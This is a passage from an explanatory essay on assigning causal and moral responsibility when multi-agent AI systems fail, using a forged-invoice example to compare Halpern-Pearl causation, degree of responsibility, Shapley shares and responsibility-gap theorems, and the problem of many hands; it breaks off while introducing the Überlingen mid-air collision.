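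An orchestrated system is easier to rerun because its work passes through one place where an investigator can save the state and edit a message. When peers run on separate machines, the investigator has to restore every agent at matching moments, along with any messages still in transit. Ma and colleagues tested DoVer only on sequential systems with a central agent, leaving out runs in which agents act at the same time. Luan and colleagues included AG2, a framework built around conversation between agents, which is closer to a peer structure. By intervening at steps that looked suspicious, they repaired 16.4% of AG2's failures and 18.8% of Magentic-One's. Reruns may therefore be about as useful without an orchestrator once someone has built the recording software, although AG2 conversations can also have an agent in charge.

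### When no single correction would have helped

A but-for cause is an event without which the harm would not have happened. In the three-yes vote, no single vote is a but-for cause, because the other two yes votes would still have approved the payment. Yet the three votes together plainly caused it. This kind of overdetermination is a standard objection to the but-for test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on the version from 2001. They represent a situation by variables, such as "the checking agent votes yes", and equations that determine how some variables depend on others. An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

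- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- The outcome would have depended on the event in some contingency, meaning a situation in which certain other variables are fixed, possibly at values they didn't really have. With the event in place, the outcome must still occur in that contingency, even if any of the steps linking the two go back to their actual values.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

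The lookup agent's vote made no difference as things were, but it meets the second condition because it would have made a difference if the checking agent had voted no. The tally would then have reached two only if both the payment agent and the lookup agent voted yes. The lookup agent's vote is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other two votes, as long as the model contains only the final tally.

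Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes was critical already, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each has degree 1/6.

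In the three-yes vote, *k* is 1, so each agent has degree 1/2. In the original orchestrated version, any warning would have stopped the payment, so the lookup agent, the checking agent and the orchestrator could each have prevented the loss alone. Each is therefore a but-for cause with degree 1.

The peer result changes if the model includes the order of events. Chockler and Halpern use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model includes only who threw, both throws are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle was already broken when his rock arrived. In this second model, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0.

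The payment agent is in Billy's position, because the second yes vote released the money before the payment agent voted. A model that records which vote triggered the release assigns the payment agent a degree of responsibility of 0 and, by the same reasoning as for Suzy, assigns the other two agents 1/2 each. Without evidence about timing, an investigator who has only the final 3–0 tally would hold the payment agent as responsible as the others.

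### Shares that add up

The degrees of responsibility add up to 3 in the orchestrated version of the vote and to 1.5 in the simple version, so they are not shares of the loss. To divide the loss, a company needs fractions that add up to one. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

To calculate it, start from a situation in which every component acts correctly, then switch them one at a time to what they really did. Each component's contribution is the amount by which the loss grows when it switches. The contribution depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

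*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of components, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *S* is the set of components that switched before component *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the loss when only the components in *S* act as they really did.

Three components can switch in six orders. In the orchestrated version, the loss requires all three to act wrongly, so it appears when the last one switches. Each component comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3. In the vote, the loss appears when the second agent switches to yes. Each agent comes second in two orders, so its share is also 1/3.

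| | Orchestrated version | Three-yes vote, tally only | Three-yes vote, with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | All three | None | None |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | Lookup 1/2, checking 1/2, payment 0 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Not calculated from the tally |

The Shapley value can divide the 40,000 euros into equal parts, but equal shares don't show the main difference between the two systems. An engineer could have prevented the orchestrated loss by repairing any one component, but would have needed at least two repairs to prevent the loss from the vote. The degree of responsibility does show this difference, but it falls as more agents approve the same mistake. A company could reduce every agent's degree to 1/6 by having eleven agents approve each invoice when six votes are enough, and it would be no less to blame for the payment.

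People seem to judge responsibility in groups in a way similar to the degree measure. In an experiment described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to individual players than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far off each player's count was.

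Neither number reflects what an agent was supposed to do or could have known. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, in a measure they call blame. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the ten knows who it is. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10, the responsibility each should have expected to bear. They add that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent to knowledge is probably the information in its context when it acted, which the company may not have saved.

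### Shares from the rerun results

The Shapley value can also turn the rerun results into shares, but it needs one more set of runs, with both reports corrected. Suppose the orchestrator pays in none of those 50 runs. The lookup agent's mistake then raises the failure rate by 20 points when the checking agent is right (from 0% to 20%) and by 70 points when it is wrong (from 10% to 80%), for an average of 45. The checking agent's mistake raises the rate by 10 points when the lookup agent is right and by 60 points when it is wrong, for an average of 35. The two averages add up to the original 80 points, so the lookup agent's share is 56% and the checking agent's is 44%.

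Shah tested this approach on a simulated process in which two steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure and a third was irrelevant. The Shapley estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, and their sum of 0.909 was close to the true total of 0.91. Each added component doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, or 51,200 runs at 50 runs per combination, so in practice tools test a random sample of orderings of the components.

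Shen and colleagues use a different method to produce shares that add up. They use their restarts to track the chance of success through a failed run. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in that chance at the step, divided by the chance at the start. The chance ends at zero, so the shares always add up to one, and a step that raised the chance gets a negative share. Tracking the chance took 331 reruns per failure on average, and they could reconstruct only 74% of the recorded runs closely enough to use.

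For the invoice, suppose each subagent independently catches this kind of forgery 80% of the time. Combined with the rerun results, this makes the chance of refusing the invoice 92% at the start, 68% after the lookup agent's clean report, 20% after the checking agent's, and zero after the approval. The shares of responsibility are 26% for the lookup agent, 52% for the checking agent and 22% for the orchestrator.

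The checking agent now has twice the lookup agent's share, although the Shapley value gave it slightly less. When the lookup agent made its mistake, the checking agent would probably still have caught the forgery, so the chance of success fell only a little. When the checking agent later made the same kind of mistake, little protection remained. The Shapley value averages over both orders of the mistakes, while Shen and colleagues' method uses only the order in which they happened. That order is reasonable for finding where a run was lost, but using it to divide blame penalizes whichever agent comes later.

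### Blaming a group that could have coordinated

Agents can also excuse themselves by citing what they expected the others to do. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he does too. Because no fisherman believes his own choice could save the fish, each bears almost no individual blame, even though the group destroys its own fishery.

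Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and what that would have cost:

group blame = *δ* × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

Here *δ* is the reduction in the probability of the harm, and *N*, which is larger than any of the costs, determines how much weight cost receives. The group's blame is the highest value among all feasible forms of coordination. If the fishermen have no common language, the cost is very high and the group's blame is close to zero. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

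Suppose the three voting agents could have shared the account numbers before voting, and that doing so would have lowered the chance of paying by 80 percentage points. If sharing had a cost of 10 and *N* is set to 100, the group's blame is 0.8 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.72. If the agents are interchangeable, each gets 0.24. Peers that can already message each other have a weak excuse, because sending one more message takes almost no effort. If the developer gave them no channel for sharing account numbers, they could not have coordinated, and the question becomes whether the developer is to blame.

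Anyone applying the formula has to estimate the costs, choose *N* and decide whose beliefs to use. It also covers only one action per agent, so it doesn't fit a long run in which agents act many times and respond to each other.

### Blame over a series of decisions

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents that make many decisions together. It concludes that no method of assigning blame is best, because some desirable properties of such a method conflict with each other. A small invented example shows one of these conflicts.

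A lookup agent can send the supplier's account number to a checking agent or keep it. The checking agent can either compare account numbers or look for signs of forgery in the layout. Out of 100 forged invoices, they catch the following:

| | Checking agent compares numbers | Checking agent examines layout |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup agent sends the number | 100 | 10 |
| Lookup agent keeps the number | 0 | 10 |

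At first, the lookup agent doesn't send the number and the checking agent tries to compare without it, so they catch none of the 100 forgeries. The checking agent could have caught 10 by changing its method, without any change in the lookup agent's behavior. If only the lookup agent had changed, by sending the number, they could have caught all 100. The Shapley value attributes 5 of the missed forgeries to the checking agent and 95 to the lookup agent.

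The checking agent then switches to examining the layout, and the two agents catch 10. Neither can now improve the result alone, but a change by both would catch the remaining 90. The Shapley value assigns 45 to each, so the checking agent's blame has risen from 5 to 45 even though it improved the result.

This is a serious fault in a measure that a company might use to decide which agents to keep. However, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions together: the shares add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share never falls when its contributions stay the same or grow. Any rule that never penalizes an improvement like the checking agent's must therefore break at least one of these conditions.

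For example, a company could blame each agent only for what it could have improved alone. An agent's blame would then always fall when it improved the result and the others stayed the same, but the shares would no longer add up to the total failure. In the rerun case, they came to 130 points for an 80-point failure rate. Here, after the checking agent improves, the two agents miss 90 forgeries and neither gets any blame.

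Triantafyllou and colleagues judge agents by average results, which suits a company deciding whether to replace one. Someone investigating a single forged invoice needs a method for particular events. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) provides one by adapting actual causation to a series of decisions by agents that each see only part of the situation. Both approaches need a model of how the agents would have acted in other circumstances. For language-model agents, the investigator would have to estimate that from reruns, with all their difficulties. Triantafyllou and colleagues also mention checking whether each agent followed its rules instead of judging it by results.

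## Decision rules that leave one agent, several or none responsible

In the three-yes vote, accounting for timing reduced the payment agent's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0. The decision rule can matter even more than timing. Some rules make exactly one agent responsible whatever happens, while others can leave several agents, or none, responsible for a harmful outcome. A company can work out which kind of rule it has before any loss occurs, because the answer depends only on what each agent may do and when.

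### The power to prevent an outcome

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) represents a decision rule as a tree. At each branching point, one agent chooses which branch to follow, and each end point is an outcome, such as "pay" or "refuse". The agents act in turn, and each knows all the earlier choices (perfect information). An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did.

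This definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to criticize it. The principle gives a necessary condition for responsibility, but Naumov and Tao use it as the whole definition.

Working backward from the end of the tree shows which agents had such a strategy. An agent can force an outcome from its own branching point if at least one branch leads to a point where it can force that outcome. At another agent's branching point, every branch must lead to such a point.

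The main example is the procedure for passing a US law, with Congress treated as a single agent. Congress can reject a bill or send it to the President, who signs or vetoes it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die. Suppose the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die. The President could have made it law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. If the President signs the bill, only Congress is responsible for the law, because Congress could have rejected the bill at the start, whereas a veto might not have stopped it.

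Four terms describe what a rule can do:

- Diffusion of responsibility is an outcome for which two or more agents are each responsible, like the failure of the vetoed bill.
- A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no agent is responsible.
- A dictator is an agent that can force every possible outcome from the start. Congress is a dictator because it can kill any bill and can pass any bill over a veto.
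- An elected dictatorship is a rule under which, on every path, some agent at some point gains the power to force every possible outcome. It can be a different agent on different paths, and no actual election is needed.

### The invoice vote

If the lookup, checking and payment agents each know the earlier votes on the forged invoice, the eight possible sequences have these results:

| Votes in order | Outcome | Responsible |
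|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Paid | No one |
| Yes, yes, no | Paid | No one |
| Yes, no, yes | Paid | Payment agent |
| No, yes, yes | Paid | Checking and payment agents |
| Yes, no, no | Refused | Checking and payment agents |
| No, yes, no | Refused | Payment agent |
| No, no, yes | Refused | No one |
| No, no, no | Refused | No one |

When all three vote yes, no agent could have guaranteed a refusal. If either the lookup agent or the checking agent had voted no, the other two agents could still have provided the two yes votes needed. The payment agent could not have stopped the payment, because it voted after the money had gone.

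If the first vote is yes and the checking agent votes no, the payment agent has the deciding vote, so it alone is responsible for the payment. If the first vote is no, both the checking agent and the payment agent are responsible, because the checking agent could have blocked the payment with a second no and the payment agent could also have stopped it. If the agents unanimously approve the same mistaken payment, none of them is responsible.

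In the orchestrated version, the orchestrator can always pay or refuse, so it alone is responsible for every outcome. The subagents are not responsible, because the orchestrator could have paid despite a warning. All three agents were but-for causes of the loss, but Naumov and Tao's definition depends on what the other agents could have done, not what they would have done.

### Why avoiding gaps requires a dictator

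*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a rule for a yes/no decision with perfect information has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

One half of the proof shows that an agent on the path is responsible if it could force either outcome, because it could then have forced the opposite of what happened.

For the other half, suppose that a rule has no gap, and follow any path to the first point where some agent can force an outcome, say a refusal. If that agent can't also force a payment, the decision can continue to a refusal without the agent ever losing its power to force a refusal or gaining the power to force a payment. No other agent can force a payment in the meantime, because two agents can't have the power to force opposite outcomes at once. Nobody could then have prevented the refusal, which contradicts the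 assumption that the rule has no gap. The agent must therefore have been able to force both outcomes.

Naumov and Tao prove that any rule without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. They first reduce the tree to its smallest equivalent, for instance by merging consecutive moves by the same agent, without changing what each agent can force. Suppose that in the reduced tree the checking agent can refuse an invoice immediately or pass it to the payment agent, which pays or refuses. If the payment agent pays, both agents are responsible, because either could have refused. A similar overlap arises whenever an earlier agent can take away an option that a later agent would otherwise have. Without diffusion, whichever agent moves last must therefore have every option open, which makes it a dictator at that point.

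With only two agents, a rule without diffusion must have a dictator from the start. This can be shown by treating the rule as a game won by the first agent to gain the power to force every outcome. In an elected dictatorship someone always wins, and in a finite game of this kind one of the two agents can guarantee a win. That agent can therefore force any outcome from the beginning.

Together, the theorems imply that when agents take a yes/no decision in turn, any rule with a gap somewhere also has diffusion somewhere. The invoice vote has both a gap and diffusion.

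Three agents can ensure that exactly one is responsible for each decision without having the same agent decide every time. Suppose a triage agent sends each invoice to either the checking agent or the payment agent, which then decides alone. The triage agent can't force either outcome, and whichever agent receives the invoice is solely responsible. A one-way handoff works like this as long as the receiving agent has full control of the decision.

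The theorem about gaps fails when a third outcome is possible, such as holding the invoice for a person to review. Suppose the first agent rules out one of the three outcomes and the second chooses between the remaining two. The second agent could always have chosen differently, so there is never a gap, yet neither agent can force every outcome. Naumov and Tao give a counterexample of this kind.

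The theorem about diffusion covers only agents that act in turn. If the three peers voted simultaneously, none of them could ever guarantee a result, so none would be responsible for anything. This is the only reason there would be no diffusion and no dictator.

### Missing information and the order of moves

Agents often don't know everything the others have done. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds two straws and Bob draws one. One of the straws would certainly have won, so under the basic definition Bob is responsible if he loses, even though he couldn't have known which one to draw. Naumov and Tao therefore also require that the agent knew which strategy would work.

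With this requirement, a missing message can change who is responsible. Suppose the votes were no, yes, yes, and the payment agent had received the checking agent's vote but not the lookup agent's, as in the exchange of six messages reconstructed earlier. Suppose also that it couldn't see whether the money had already gone. A no from the payment agent would have stopped the payment, but it couldn't have known that, because there might already have been two yes votes. If the checking agent knew of the lookup agent's no, the checking agent alone is responsible.

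Gap-free rules and elected dictatorships also match less closely. There is still no gap if, on every path, some agent at some point knows how to force either outcome. But some gap-free rules don't meet this condition. Naumov and Tao prove only that in a gap-free rule, every path has an agent that knows how to force one outcome and has a strategy to force the other, perhaps without knowing what it is. A rule can meet this weaker condition and still have a gap. If Bob can also give up instead of drawing a straw, he knows how to lose by giving up and has a winning straw available, but no one is responsible if he draws the losing one.

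The order in which agents act can also change who is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies rules under which each agent acts once in a fixed order, and it assigns responsibility only for harmful outcomes. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition and are disqualified unless Ann's costume is the same colour as Bob's or Charles's. Each chooses from the same three colours. If they choose simultaneously, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses first, each man could match her, so both are responsible. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible.

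Changing the order wouldn't help with the invoice vote, because the three votes count equally and only the agents' names would move in the table. It also can't remove diffusion that exists when the agents act simultaneously, because an agent that could have prevented the harm without knowing the others' choices could still have prevented it after learning some of them.

A company can check a small rule by hand, as in the invoice table. For a rule written out as a full tree, *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows that the time needed to check for a gap grows in proportion to the tree's size. But the tree can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so Jiang and Naumov consider rules written as compact logical formulas. They prove that checking that a rule has no diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking that it has no gaps is Π₃-complete, which means that no efficient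 method is likely to work for every large system. Surprisingly, checking that a rule has neither problem is only Π₂-complete, which puts it in an easier class than checking for gaps alone.

### What the theorems show about orchestrators

An agent with the final say leaves no responsibility gap, so these results seem to favour orchestrators, but such an agent doesn't rule out diffusion, as the example of Congress shows. Suppose an orchestrator approves a genuine invoice and a payment agent can pay it or send it back. If the payment agent sends it back, the orchestrator can insist on payment or give up. If the orchestrator gives up, both agents are responsible for the supplier not being paid. The orchestrator is solely responsible for every outcome only if no subagent can ever decide the outcome itself.

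An orchestrator that could decide alone remains responsible if it lets its subagents vote instead. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a university dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members never are.

A bigger limitation is that the definition is based on an agent's power over the outcome, not on fault. If a lookup agent invents a clean report and the orchestrator relies on it, the orchestrator, not the lookup agent, is responsible for the payment under this definition, because it was free to ignore the report.

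Requiring knowledge doesn't solve this problem. The orchestrator remains responsible for the loss of 40,000 euros because it knew that refusing to pay would prevent any loss to a forger, even though it didn't know that the invoice was forged. If the investigator instead defines the harm as a wrong decision, either paying a forged invoice or refusing a genuine one, no agent is responsible. The orchestrator is then like Bob with the straws, since one of its two actions was right but it couldn't tell which. The same run therefore has one responsible agent or none, depending on how the investigator describes the harm.

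The theorems can therefore help a company see which agent had the power to stop a payment, and so where another check would have an effect, but not whether that agent did its job badly.

Other definitions give different answers. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe responsibility for "seeing to" a harm, which falls on the agent whose action removed the last chance to avoid it. In the three-yes vote, this is the checking agent. Shi also requires the agent to have had the power to guarantee the outcome from the start and to have kept it throughout. The checking agent didn't have that power at the start, so under Shi's definition no one is responsible for seeing to the payment.

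Shi also asks who is responsible for the gap itself. In the three-yes vote, if the lookup agent had voted no instead, the other two agents would both have been responsible for any payment. The lookup agent could therefore have prevented the gap, though not the payment. The checking agent could have prevented the gap in the same way.

Shi notes that responsibility for a gap often lies outside the group of agents, with the managers who assign tasks or the bodies that set the rules. Shi's example is Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana who could be freed only if a clemency board and the governor both agreed. In 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected it and the board had then refused clemency, no one would have been responsible for Beach's continued imprisonment under either of Shi's definitions, but the legislature would have been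 responsible for the gap because it could have passed the bill. The Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

### Several responsible agents as a safeguard

Naumov and Tao regard diffusion of responsibility as generally undesirable because each responsible agent can blame the others. For AI agents that make mistakes, Mohsen and Naumov instead want at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that several agents each have a chance to prevent the harm. They call this property peer *k*-oversight.

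In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, six factories discharge waste into three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. A single AI agent that controls all six factories is the only one responsible if fish die. If three agents control two factories each, in a suitable order, two of them are responsible for any deaths. The same is possible with two agents that control three factories each. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too.

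The company with the forged invoice could get 3-oversight of payments by letting each of its three agents veto them, which would make all three responsible for every payment. If the lookup or checking agent vetoed a genuine invoice, though, no agent would be responsible for the refusal, because none could have forced the payment through. A company that worries more about fraud than about late payments might accept this. But the vetoes would provide little protection if all three agents ran on the same model and missed the same forgery.

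Merging agents, by contrast, closes the responsibility gap. If one agent cast both the checking and payment votes, it could force either result and would be responsible for every outcome. However, the system would lose the protection of needing two agents to agree.

### Responsibility voids in committees

Philosophers and economists were already debating such gaps in human committees, often calling them responsibility voids. Much of the debate concerns a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. In Philip Pettit's version, which Da Silva (2024) discusses in *Responsibility Gaps*, a three-member committee decides whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. The same puzzle could arise if three agents vote separately on three conditions for paying an invoice, and the company pays if each condition gets a majority.

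| | Supplier on file? | Account number matches? | Goods arrived? | Would the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Payment agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The company pays, although every agent thinks it shouldn't. Pettit argued that in such cases no member is responsible for the decision. According to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), he held that the group itself can be responsible even when none of its members is. Christian List and Pettit later developed the idea of a group agent, an organized group whose judgments can differ from those of its members. Duijf and Van De Putte count List and Pettit among those who think this voting procedure can produce responsibility voids.

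Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree with Naumov and Tao about the committee because they use a weaker test. Under this test, a person capable of acting responsibly is responsible for an outcome if their action causally contributed to it and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. The person doesn't need to have been able to prevent the outcome alone. If the three voting agents in the original invoice case were people, each would be responsible for the unanimous yes, because each could have voted no.

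In the discursive dilemma, any one agent could have blocked the payment by voting no on a condition that it believed was met. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative, so they find no responsibility void. Their argument is less convincing for AI agents, because a company that instructs an agent to report whether the goods arrived doesn't want it to give a false answer to influence the payment.

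They do accept that responsibility voids occur elsewhere. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between a station and a café. If the friends guess differently, neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

Braham and van Hees also identify a problem they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie works on econometrics. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

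Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a rule that never produces voids or fragmentation must have a dictator. They define responsibility differently from Naumov and Tao but reach a similar conclusion, which is some evidence that the problem doesn't depend on one particular definition. Of the three options, they would accept fragmentation. They reject dictators because concentrated power is dangerous and a single decision-maker loses the benefit of other people's knowledge, and they reject voids because culpable managers could escape responsibility for serious corporate harms.

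Braham and van Hees consider only individuals, but they acknowledge that treating the group as an agent could fill some responsibility voids. Holding the group of three voting programs responsible would be of little practical use, because neither the group nor its members can compensate anyone. The company that set up the vote can, and it also chose the rule that allowed the void.

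## The problem of many hands in organizations and in agent systems

The company that let three agents vote on invoices can replace the lost 40,000 euros, but that doesn't settle who inside it was responsible. Suppose an engineer wrote the voting rule, a product manager asked for faster payments, a finance director agreed that no person had to review them, and an auditor approved the design after reading a summary. All four contributed to the loss, although none of them chose to pay a forger.

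The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where she listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. A company that explains a bad payment by saying "the agent decided" is blaming the computer in much the same way.

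Ibo van de Poel and colleagues use a stricter definition in a 2015 book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. For them, the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it. This is close to the formal responsibility gaps that some voting rules produce. Thompson's version may disappear after a thorough investigation, because the responsible people may exist and merely be hard to identify, but investigation can't resolve van de Poel's version because no individual in the group meets the conditions for responsibility.

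### Thompson's criteria for personal responsibility

Thompson rejects two common answers to the problem. One assigns responsibility to whoever heads the chain of command, although superiors have only limited control over their subordinates. The other assigns it to the group as a whole. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson objects that this makes every member equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each did. He does not object to fining an organization, as long as someone also looks for responsible individuals.

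In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines the excuses that people in organizations tend to offer. Thompson holds that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organization, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the harm would not have happened without it. If three managers approved the invoice system when only two approvals were needed, none of them can avoid responsibility by arguing that the other two were enough.

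"I didn't know" is an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee this particular forgery doesn't excuse the finance director, because forged invoices are a common fraud and agents sometimes miss them. "I had no choice" usually means that every option was unpleasant, as for Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. A product manager under pressure to speed up payments could still have asked for a person to review the large ones.

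These judgments come in degrees. But *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of the 1980 article, argues that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. An investigator who follows Thompson therefore doesn't need to convert the findings about people into percentages, as one might with the Shapley value.

Thompson concedes that the method has a limit, because after a great disaster all the individuals' mistakes may still seem small beside the harm. He therefore also asks who had the knowledge and power to repair a defective organization and failed to. He wants each organization to name overseers who will answer for its design in future. This approach still requires finding out what individuals did. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, and its report contains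 phrases such as "information was not shared." Thompson complains that nobody can tell from such a phrase whose job needs redesigning.

### Whether a chain of command solves the problem

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out four models of accountability in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). Who is responsible for the forged invoice depends on which model is applied.

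| Model | Who answers for the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The company as a whole | The cost may fall on staff and owners who had no part in it |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top | That person may have known nothing about it |
| Collective | Everyone involved, equally | Someone who objected gets the same blame as someone who ignored the objection |
| Individual | Each person, according to what they did | Someone has to establish what each person did |

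*Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of clinical research in Sweden, uses the same four options. It warns that when a whole team is responsible for a task, the task can become nobody's responsibility.

The hierarchical model is attractive because everyone knows in advance which officeholder will be held responsible for errors, and victims don't have to reconstruct the company's internal decisions. That officeholder also has a strong reason to supervise the others.

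However, knowing who must answer is different from knowing who was at fault. Thompson points out that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little, and that doing so often ends the search for anyone else responsible. A chief executive could accept full responsibility for the invoice, keep their job, and leave the voting rule unchanged.

Blame can also move down the chain to the nearest person, as it did to the safety driver in the Uber case. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who absorbs the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation. Suppose the company responds to the forgery by making a clerk approve every payment, and the agents send the clerk 300 payments an hour. The clerk is now the named person in charge of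 every payment, but can't reliably stop a bad one with only 12 seconds to review each.

### Orchestrators with authority but little visibility

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that an orchestrator does not solve the problem of many hands among agents, even though it resembles the top of a chain of command. On this view, the chain of command in human organizations limits the problem by determining who bears ultimate responsibility. Multi-agent systems lack this remedy because an orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of its subagents' reasoning, while a subagent controls its own work without knowing the wider context.

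Solozobov supports the argument by rating four kinds of automated system on six types of evidence, including the information behind a decision, its logic and any record of someone overriding it. Without extra recording, systems with fixed rules produce five of the six types, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, machine learning with a human reviewer produces one, and multi-agent systems produce none. With additional records, two of the six are partly recoverable in multi-agent systems. The ratings are Solozobov's own, and no experiment tested them.

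The point about visibility is sound. In the log for the forged invoice, the orchestrator received "no problems" from the lookup agent and could not tell which account number the agent had seen. But human superiors often have the same difficulty, which is one of Thompson's reasons for rejecting the hierarchical model. The more important difference between a manager and an orchestrator is that a company can question, demote or dismiss a manager who supervised badly. Putting a named person above the orchestrator would give the company someone to hold accountable, but that person would see no more than the orchestrator does unless the company also improved the records.

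Solozobov also writes that control is spread across agents, none of which determines the outcome alone. This is true of the three voting peers, but not of the orchestrator in the invoice case, which could have refused the payment by itself. Because the paper defines agentic AI as systems with an orchestrator, it doesn't compare them with peer-to-peer systems, which the description fits better.

In the TraceElephant tests, a program named the right agent more than half the time without seeing the agents' inputs, so the further claim that attribution is structurally impossible without suitable traces between agents is too strong. But such a program can't establish whether the agent had permission to do what it did. Solozobov proposes that systems record each delegated task and its limits, what the subagent was authorized to do, and which agent produced each part of the result. These records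 would help distinguish a subagent that exceeded its instructions from an orchestrator that gave bad ones. Solozobov acknowledges that an outside vendor may not supply them, and that an agent's own account of its reasons needs support from other evidence.

### The Überlingen collision

A mid-air collision in 2002 shows what can happen when a central authority and a peer-to-peer system both direct the same participants. On the night of July 1, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen, Germany, with a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on both planes died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second.

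Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which also handled that part of German airspace. Peter Nielsen, a controller in Zurich, was directing all the traffic alone because his colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. Nielsen had to work at two adjacent stations on two radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching the airport at Friedrichshafen.

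Technicians were also changing the control center's systems. The work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning of approaching aircraft, and Nielsen didn't realize the warning was off. The backup telephone then failed, and he tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich to warn Nielsen.

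Each aircraft also had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of ground control. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The units therefore resemble agents in a peer-to-peer system.

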